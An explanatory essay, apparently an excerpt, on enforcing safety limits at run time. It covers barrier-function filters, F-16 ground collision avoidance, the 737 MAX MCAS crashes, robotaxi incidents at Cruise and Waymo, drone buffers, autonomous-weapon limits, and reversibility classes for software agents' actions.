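
*h = d − v² ÷ 2b*

This is the distance to spare after a full stop. At 30 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 75 m, so at 100 m from the wall *h* is 25 m. If *u* is the car's acceleration, with braking counted as negative, working out dh/dt turns the filter's condition into

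*u ≤ b × (αh ÷ v − 1)*

The constant α determines how early the filter steps in:

| α (per second) | Where a car at 30 m/s must start to slow | What the filter permits at 30 m/s and 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 135 m from the wall | braking at 3.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1 | 105 m | braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 2 | 90 m | anything up to an acceleration of 4 m/s² |

The filter brakes early and gently when α is small, and later and harder when α is large. If the driver is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. When *h* reaches zero, all three versions require full braking.

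In this example, full braking makes dh/dt zero, so a permitted command always exists while the car is inside the safe set. This works because *h* accounts for the brakes. If *h* were only the distance to the wall, dh/dt would be minus the speed, which no command can change instantly, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

In other cases the filter may find no permitted command. On ice that halves the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 150 m to stop and has only 100 m. Two limits can also conflict, for example when a lorry follows so closely that braking hard would cause a collision behind. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a separate fallback for these cases.

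It is better to know in advance where a machine could be left with no permitted command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify a region in which a permitted command will always exist, given the limits of the machine's actuators. The method applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, with similarly simple safety limits. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how far the safety guarantee holds when the model of the machine is slightly wrong.

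### The last moment to pull out of a dive

For an aircraft diving at the ground, a simplified calculation gives the height at which an enforcer has to act. Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 m/s (about 490 knots) with its nose 30 degrees below the horizon, and the fallback is a 5 g pull-up. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc of a circle:

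*height lost = speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ 4g*

This gives about 213 m. The aircraft is descending at 125 m/s, so a half-second delay before the pull-up adds 63 m. The monitor must therefore act at least 276 m above the ground.

| Speed | Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in half a second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 30° | 213 m | 63 m | 276 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 307 m | 75 m | 382 m |
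| 250 m/s | 45° | 467 m | 88 m | 555 m |

The calculation assumes constant speed, flat ground, level wings and a full 5 g from the first instant. A real aircraft may have to roll upright first. If the roll takes two seconds in the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 250 m during it, more than in the pull-up itself. Because a minimum height of 300 m would be ample in one of these dives and fatal in another, the computer has to recalculate the limit continuously.

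### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The system that saved the student is called Auto GCAS, for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and starts this recovery when the path meets the terrain plus a buffer. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

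The developers ranked their requirements in an order that may look odd for a safety device:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first requirement, the system must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the pull-up, and when a component it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the second, the system must stay inactive during landings. The pilot can also switch it off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

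Collision avoidance came last because a false activation could lead pilots to turn the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance.

The developers therefore needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to begin to avoid bothering an alert pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds is about 188 m of height. The computer should therefore start the recovery between about 464 m, where an alert pilot would already have pulled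 up, and 276 m, where starting it would leave the aircraft scraping the ground.

The fallback is also deliberately simple. It uses one standard manoeuvre, which engineers can verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training, even though a computer could work out the best escape for each situation.

Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That result shows only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 560.

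AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest published count found as of October 2026. An earlier count from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, published in Defence Blog, was 9 aircraft and 10 pilots.

A count of saves is hard to interpret by itself. It leaves out unnecessary activations, hours flown, and any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, for instance because the pilot had turned the system off or the aircraft was too slow for it to act. Some of the pilots counted might have recovered without help, though probably few, since the system activates only when an alert pilot would already have acted. Others might have ejected. DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. At that ratio, 11 crashes would have killed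 about eight people.

The older figures also imply about 2.6 such crashes a year, so the fleet would have had 11 in a little over four years, but the system has been in service for about 12 years. The difference might reflect a smaller fleet, better training, or crashes that the system didn't prevent, and the count isn't enough to tell which. Comparing terrain crashes per flight hour with and without the system would give much better evidence. Still, the student's aircraft in 2016 would very likely have been lost without the system, and a handful of such cases is enough to show that it works.

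### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, partly so that pilots would not need new simulator training. When the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Like a run-time assurance system, MCAS overrode the pilots when a measurement crossed a threshold, although it was not formally such a system.

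On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to a summary by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. MCAS relied on that one sensor, so it pushed the nose down when it didn't need to.

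Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at low speed, but did not limit the total across activations. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch, but using the switch also reset MCAS, which could then act again five seconds later. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees three times and a pilot moved it back by only 1.5 degrees each time, it would end up 3 degrees further nose-down than at the start.

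Late in the flight, the recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the control column, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude. US rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time with both hands.

Boeing had considered a false activation during design. In the simulator, its engineers tested a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but never the full 2.5 degrees. They discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, assuming the pilots would fully correct each movement. Because Boeing classed the hazard as no worse than "major", the rules did not require the detailed failure analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

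Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain reacted in less than two seconds by pulling back on the column, but this did not stop MCAS, which kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the electric switch.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then cut off electrical power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The failure was recoverable for a crew that found the cut-off switches in time. The captain's written report did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn what had worked.

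In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, according to a Reuters report in Malaysiakini. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

### What makes an enforcer sound

The proof for Simplex requires a fallback that works from every state in which the switch can occur. Because MCAS relied on one unchecked sensor, it could activate whenever that sensor was wrong, including during a normal climb close to the ground. Pushing the nose down may be right near a stall, but it is dangerous in a low climb. Engineers therefore have to examine what the fallback does when the monitor triggers it by mistake.

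Automatic enforcement of a limit first requires independent sensors. Code7700, an aviation author's website, explains that conventional systems that push the nose down near a stall usually use two sensors and stop pushing if these disagree. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, but the flight computer running MCAS was not set up to use it. A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault but not which sensor is right, so the protection has to switch off, which is acceptable only if the crew can fly safely without it. With three sensors, a system can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, unless ice or a shared maintenance error affects two at once.

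A system that automatically enforces a limit needs a bound on its total effect as well as on each intervention. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system pulls up hard, at 5 g, but it stops once the path is clear, and the pilot can interrupt it. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once per event.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can make it very sensitive. Suppose a fighter jet's monitor triggered one false recovery in 1,000 flight hours and a real emergency came once in 100,000. Pilots would experience 100 false recoveries for each real one, and most would turn the system off long before they needed it.

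Finally, engineers have to test the fallback at full strength and with realistic human responses. The F-16 tests ran the complete manoeuvre repeatedly. Boeing's simulator sessions covered a weaker version of the failure and relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond.

### Filters around learned controllers

Run-time assurance is especially attractive for neural networks because engineers can rarely prove how a network will behave in every situation. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. Engineers also use such a filter as a "shield" during training, so the network can learn by trial and error without wrecking the machine.

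Automatic enforcement works best when the network only chooses commands. If the network also interprets the camera images, and the monitor relies on that interpretation, one error can cause both to fail. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian will steer towards a space that the monitor also treats as empty. The monitor then needs another source of information, such as radar, just as MCAS needed a second angle-of-attack sensor.

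Recent theory has found problems even in filters that always keep the machine inside the safe set. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points, endless loops and unbounded paths. Suppose a network steers a robot towards a spot directly behind a pillar. The filter may cancel the forward command exactly, leaving the robot permanently stopped in front of the pillar. The robot avoids a collision but never reaches its destination, and a car that stops like this in a traffic lane may be in danger. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) examines a related problem, in which quantities that the filter does not constrain may grow out of control while *h* stays positive.

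The certificates that Mousavi and colleagues derived apply regardless of what sends the commands, so they would cover a neural network as well as a conventional program. Their examples are a textbook model of motion and an aircraft model. Such results are mathematical guarantees about a model and are not yet comparable to the F-16's years of service.

Most filters also check only the next few seconds of movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and extends the check to higher-level commands. Its monitor checks whether a vehicle that accepts a command could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For example, a car low on charge might follow a new route without hitting anything but then be unable to reach a charging point.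 The monitor has to reject such a route while the car still has enough charge to take another.

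## Driverless vehicles, drones and autonomous weapons

Engineers have to specify a driverless car's limits before a monitor can keep the car within them. They call these limits the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the automated driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016, uses the domain to define its levels of automation. At Level 3, the system drives within its domain and a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a stop by itself if it can't continue. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles and often have nobody inside who can drive them.

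### How companies write a domain and check it

The manufacturer defines the domain. AVSC, an industry consortium, considers it part of the product's design and says outsiders largely can't specify it because developers' sensors and software differ so much. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary for describing a domain. It covers scenery (roads and junctions), the environment (weather, light, radio connections) and moving things such as traffic.

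Two permits that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued in September 2021 show how short a published domain can be. They went to Cruise, which General Motors owned, and to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company:

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Designated parts of San Francisco | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties |
| Highest speed limit | 30 mph | 65 mph |
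| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | No restriction stated |
| Weather | Light rain and light fog | Rain and light fog |

Waymo has since greatly widened its domain. In November 2025 it began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

The entries in such a table depend on one another. Suppose a car needs one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². From 65 mph, it stops in about 134 m. If fog cuts its sensor range to 100 m, it can't safely exceed about 55 mph, and at 50 m, about 37 mph. The definition of "light fog" therefore has to be different for a freeway and a side street.

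Some ways of leaving the domain are easy to foresee. The car's software compares its position with a stored map, so it can reject any route that leaves the mapped area. Weather is harder to judge, because the car has to infer it from rain sensors, forecasts and the distance at which its sensors still detect objects. A dirty or broken sensor also narrows the range of conditions the car can handle, even on a clear day.

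The monitor has to act before the car reaches the limits of its operational envelope. If the next freeway exit is 3 km away and the car is travelling at 25 m/s, it needs two minutes to get there. If the fog becomes too thick for the car before then, the car has to slow down among faster traffic or stop beside it.

### The minimal risk condition

A car that can't continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may need to stop because it has broken down, its driving system has failed, or it has left the domain it was designed to operate in.

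The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" under J3016 need not have minimal risk, and that the standard disclaims any safety scope. A car that stops on a railway crossing meets the definition because it is stable and stopped.

ISO (2024) distinguishes two basic manoeuvres, stopping in the traffic lane and stopping on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane mostly requires brakes. Reaching the shoulder also requires working steering, good sensors and a gap in the traffic, so a badly damaged car has fewer places to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues that designers need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions instead of a single one.

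In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two is a global technical regulation, which has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. The other, Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's approvals. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes both as formally adopted, but that is premature for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) still called a draft in a notice of 30 July. The parties have six months from that date to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do.

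The new texts use the more modest name "*mitigated* risk condition". *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, summarises proposed guidance that the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. The rules leave most of this choice to the manufacturer. They rely more on its safety management, written safety case and later monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

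United States federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but companies do not need federal approval of an operating domain before they drive in it. States such as California issue the permits.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Koopman assembled the timeline from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from a law firm and filed with a state regulator:

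| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A wheel-slip fault triggers a second stop |
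| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to two errors. The software could make an emergency stop or drive to the edge of the outermost lane, and it chose the lane edge because it misread the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't register the car as being there and drove on. It might have continued for up to 100 feet. The car stopped because of a fault unrelated to detecting people, in which one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others because the woman's body was in the way.

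Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian in the first impact, while Koopman stresses that the car had time to stop if it had braked at once. The figures support both, because to stop in time the car had to brake the moment she landed in its lane, which left no time to detect her. Koopman's better point is that the car would have had more time if it had slowed down earlier. It had sped up while she was still crossing its lane, and nearly five seconds before the impact its software predicted that her path and the Nissan's would meet.

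The dragging is much less open to argument. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before driving off, and the remote assistants connected when it was already moving. Even Exponent says an attentive driver would have investigated before driving on. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision.

Pulling over was the wrong fallback here, though it is a sound one after a scrape, and the software selected it using the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. When the software can't determine what kind of crash has occurred, it should use the fallback that would do less harm if its classification were wrong. On a city street, staying put after a scrape blocks a lane for some minutes, whereas driving off with someone under the car may kill them. The right default depends on the road, because staying put on a dark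 freeway could be the deadlier mistake.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary", according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise has since gone out of business.

### The San Francisco power failure

Cruise's robotaxis had gotten stuck in traffic before, so the company had a reason to want its cars out of the way. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the design. Two years later, Waymo had trouble because its cars stayed where they were.

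On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

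The cars' rule was to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up.

A queue like this grows quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and the cars send 40. After ten minutes 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than three minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile the waiting cars hold up other traffic. (These figures are invented, since Waymo's account does not say how many cars stalled or for how long.)

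Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which is another possible cause, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Every car's fallback relied on the same staff, and perhaps the same network, so the cars shared a cause of failure, as Air Transat's two engines did.

Koopman, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". He has a good case, since power cuts are common and an earthquake would cause a larger one when fire engines need the streets. Waymo had used the confirmation checks successfully in smaller outages, but it had plenty of staff for each car then, so it had in effect tested a different system.

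Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This shortens the queue but removes some of the human checks. The alternative is to limit the fleet. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official emergency message. The European Union has used a cruder limit since 2022, capping registrations of certain driverless vehicles at 1,500 a year for each type. The cap limits how many cars can fail together, though it doesn't make any of them safer.

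The new UN rules may not require manufacturers to report such events. An SAE working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. They do not have to report when the car reaches one in an unsafe place, or when a conflict occurs on the way there. Waymo's stalled cars might fall under the first gap, and Cruise's dragging under the second, although other rules would still have required Cruise to report the crash.

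### What Waymo's crash figures cover

Waymo's safety record is otherwise good. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's published comparison, they had roughly 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

The difference is too large to be chance, though Waymo made the comparison itself and had to estimate the human rate. Its operating domain in that period was mostly city streets in warm places, so the figure is little evidence of safety on freeways and no evidence of safety in snow. Deaths are too rare to compare, since human drivers would have had only one or two over the same distance at the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Crash rates also don't count incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

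Sources give different counts of pedestrian injuries involving Cruise cars. The law firm's report on Cruise, citing the company, describes the October 2023 crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's summary lists five Cruise collisions with pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The two sources may cover different dates, or NHTSA may include cars with a safety driver on board.

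### Layers of space around a drone

A drone can't pull over, and if its motors stop it falls. Aviation authorities therefore pay as much attention to the ground beneath and around it as to the drone. SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS, arranges that space in layers:

1. The *flight geography* is the planned volume, where the drone flies normally.
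2. The *contingency volume* surrounds it. A drone that strays into this layer has to turn back, hover or land.
3. The *ground risk buffer* lies outside both. If the drone is about to leave the contingency volume, the crew or an automatic system ends the flight, and the drone should come down within the buffer.

An operator also has to assess the area beyond the buffer. If there is a crowd there, SORA requires stronger evidence that the drone can't reach it.

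Suppose a company wants to survey a square field, 200 m on each side, with a drone that flies at up to 15 m/s. The company allows 7 m for errors in position, 15 m for a one-second reaction and 23 m for braking at 5 m/s², so the contingency volume must extend 45 m beyond the field on every side. The top of that volume is 80 m above the ground. A common starting rule is to make the buffer as wide as that height, which adds another 80 m on every side. The total area is then a square 450 m on each side, about five times the area of the field.

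The buffer also has to suit the way the flight ends. If the system cuts the motors at the outer edge of the contingency volume, the drone falls for about four seconds and travels 61 m horizontally (ignoring air resistance), which is well inside the buffer. If a pilot cuts them instead and takes two seconds to press the button, the drone lands 91 m out, beyond the buffer. A parachute makes the impact gentler, but a drone descending at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind drifts 128 m. An operator who adds a parachute without enlarging the buffer may therefore put more people at risk of being hit.

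Flight termination often destroys the drone, a loss the operator accepts in advance to avoid injuring people. The termination system should work independently of the autopilot, since a frozen autopilot can't keep the drone inside its boundary.

### Weapons: all the limits come before impact

Weapons differ from the other systems in this section because their purpose is to cause harm. A strike on the wrong target can't be undone, so every limit has to apply before the strike. The US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition includes a drone that circles over an area and attacks any radar it finds, but not a homing missile that a pilot aims at a particular ship.

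The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Limits on target type, area and duration partly compensate for this.

A limit on target type depends on how accurately the computer's criteria describe the target. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal was also not working. The Patriot crew had to approve the shot, but they had about a minute to decide and assumed the computer's classification was right.

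Limits on area and duration have to be set together. Suppose a commander has checked that a circle with a radius of 2 km contains no civilians. A bus just outside it, travelling at 15 m/s, can reach the centre in a little over two minutes. If the weapon searches for 20 minutes, the commander would have to know about every vehicle within 18 km of the circle, or keep watching and be able to call off the attack.

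Like any other recovery action, calling off a strike has a time limit. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and can't be steered away in the last three, the operator has 17 seconds to notice a bus near the target, decide and send the command. Jamming can cut the radio link, so the weapon also needs a fallback that works without the operator, such as flying back or coming down in an empty place.

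### The US directive and the Red Cross committee

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from that review, including operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from incoming missiles.

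The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published its recommendations in 2021. It wants a treaty with two bans and a set of limits:

| | US directive | Red Cross committee |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Testing and senior review | Ban |
| Attacks aimed at people | Allowed under the laws of war | Ban |
| Other targets | Commander decides, under the laws of war | Only certain types, such as objects that are military by nature |
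| Area and duration | Must match the commander's intentions | Binding limits, also on scale |
| Civilians nearby | Precautions under the laws of war | Limits on the situation, such as use only where there are none |
| Human intervention | Attack ends or operator gives input if the limits can't be met | Supervision, with time to intervene and switch off |

The argument for the US approach is strongest for defensive weapons. A ship under attack by several missiles may have seconds to respond, and people would die if it held fire. The system defending it targets objects, covers a small area, and runs only while someone supervises it. The US government also argues that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that better sensors could spare civilians whom a tired soldier might hit. A fixed list of bans could rule out such improvements.

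The committee's argument is strongest where the target is a person. A tank remains a military object after the weapon is released, but a soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time and can then no longer be lawfully attacked. Recognising this takes judgement that no sensor can reliably provide. The committee also objects that users who don't choose the particular target can't properly make the decisions the law requires of them.

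The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggests. The committee's limits would allow a ship's missile defence, and the US directive already requires limits on time and place. They disagree about who sets the outermost limits. Under the directive, a commander can order a wide search lasting many hours if the weapon passes review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The committee would prohibit all commanders from ordering some of those missions.

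For attacks on people, the committee has the better case. The weapon may have to detect a surrender that happens after its release, and if it misses the signal and kills the person, neither the operator nor a later review can undo the death. A ban would be a military disadvantage, especially against an enemy who ignores it, and governments that expect to fight such an enemy have reason to hesitate.

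## Which actions of a software agent can be undone

A software agent can send an email, delete a record or pay an invoice with one tool call. If the call was a mistake, somebody may be able to restore the previous state exactly, or only make up for part of the damage. An operator who wants the agent to work unsupervised has to know which of these applies before the agent acts. Researchers first studied this problem in robots and other machines that learn by trial and error, because such machines can break things while they practise.

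### Learning machines that keep a way back

Most methods for exploring an unfamiliar environment assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical machines would break before they had explored much. Their learner therefore explores only in ways that leave it a route home. The experimenter chooses a safety level δ and may recall the learner at an unpredictable moment. A plan is acceptable only if

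*chance of getting home after a recall ≥ δ*

With δ set to 0.95, a helicopter learning to fly would have at least a 95 percent chance of landing safely whenever its owner ended the flight.

A learner can reliably undo an action only if it also knows the way back. Suppose a robot can drop into a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff. A way home exists, but a robot that can't tell the exits apart has only a 50 percent chance of taking it. A company is in a similar position if one of its two backups is corrupt, it doesn't know which, and it has time to restore only one.

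Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that a list of safe states or actions isn't enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of plans that it can guarantee are safe, and misses some other safe plans.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a related method on a map of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres. A version that ignored the need to return was soon in a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method explored the safe ground around a crater without driving into it.

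Agents can also learn to undo their actions. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two controllers together, one to do a task and one to return the machine to its starting state. Before each action, the program estimates how likely the second controller is to succeed if the action is taken. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the second controller takes over. In a small grid world, raising the minimum acceptable estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. A simulated robot that pushed a puck reached the usual performance with half the manual resets.

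This is similar to the run-time assurance that protects the F-16, except that the learner has to learn its fallback, and nobody proves that the fallback works. The learner's estimates are poor early in training, so it still sometimes gets stuck. Eysenbach and colleagues reduced the problem by training several estimators and, in the most cautious setting, blocking an action if any of them gave it a low value.

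In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for losing options, called *relative reachability*. It compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could reach if it had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so it receives a penalty even if its designers never mentioned vases. But the robot will still break the vase if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

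In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated from experience whether actions can be reversed. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) explains that their program learns whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse change. If the data contains many examples of glasses breaking and none of them reassembling, the program classifies breaking a glass as irreversible. The method can wrongly classify an action as irreversible, such as deleting a file, if nobody in the data ever tried to undo it.

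Later work kept the idea but changed the estimator. *When to Ask for Help* trains a classifier to detect irreversible states so that a learner can request help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for judging reversibility over a fixed, short period and for using one threshold everywhere. Its own method updates the estimate during operation and adds an explicit rollback. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) provides a benchmark for learners that nobody resets.

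Most recent schemes for software agents rely on people to state beforehand which of each tool's actions can be undone. An agent working in a company's live accounts can't learn this by repeatedly deleting things, the way a simulated robot can learn where a cliff edge is by falling off it thousands of times.

### Four classes or five levels

Two schemes from 2026 grade an agent's actions by what can happen afterwards. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, use five levels called Reversibility Classes and attach a default rule to each:

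| What can happen afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Idempotent, such as reading a file | R0: act |
| Exact restoration | Reversible, such as creating a file | R1: act, then notify |
| An acceptable substitute at a limited cost | Compensable, such as booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | R2: ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Recovery that needs another person or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3: ask every time |
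| No recovery | Irreversible, such as a settled payment | R4: never act alone |

The word "idempotent" is a slightly unfortunate choice. It normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Deleting a file fits that description, even though it changes something.

Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their minds halfway through a task, and argue that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are. If the agent has only read files and made exact edits, it can adapt to almost any new instruction with little effort. If it has booked a restaurant, the change costs a cancellation fee. If it has made a final payment that conflicts with the new instruction, it can't fully comply.

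The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the claim is hard to dispute but not very surprising. Zhai and colleagues add that only changes to the tools or the workflow, not a better planner, can reduce these costs. That is true once the agent has acted, but before then a better planner could have asked the user about the restaurant or left the booking until last.

They also propose a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes, as a measure of how hard a task will be to revise. An agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether it makes one payment or a thousand, so the ratio is a poor measure of exposure unless the agent uses its tools about equally often.

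In tests with simulated tools, one agent responded to a new instruction by going back to just before the earliest costly action that conflicted with it, keeping everything earlier. Another agent undid everything and started again. A language model scored the first agent's final results at 3.07 out of 5 and the second's at 3.17. The first agent discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second. The first agent used more computation, about 137,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text) compared with 117,000.

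### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi let an action count as exactly restorable only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone has recorded the whole previous state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

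A log of old values may meet only the first condition. A nightly backup that only an administrator can restore fails the second condition and lacks anything written since the previous night.

Applied to five common actions, the definitions give a range for most of them:

| Action | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | R1: the agent saved the old version | R4: no copy exists |
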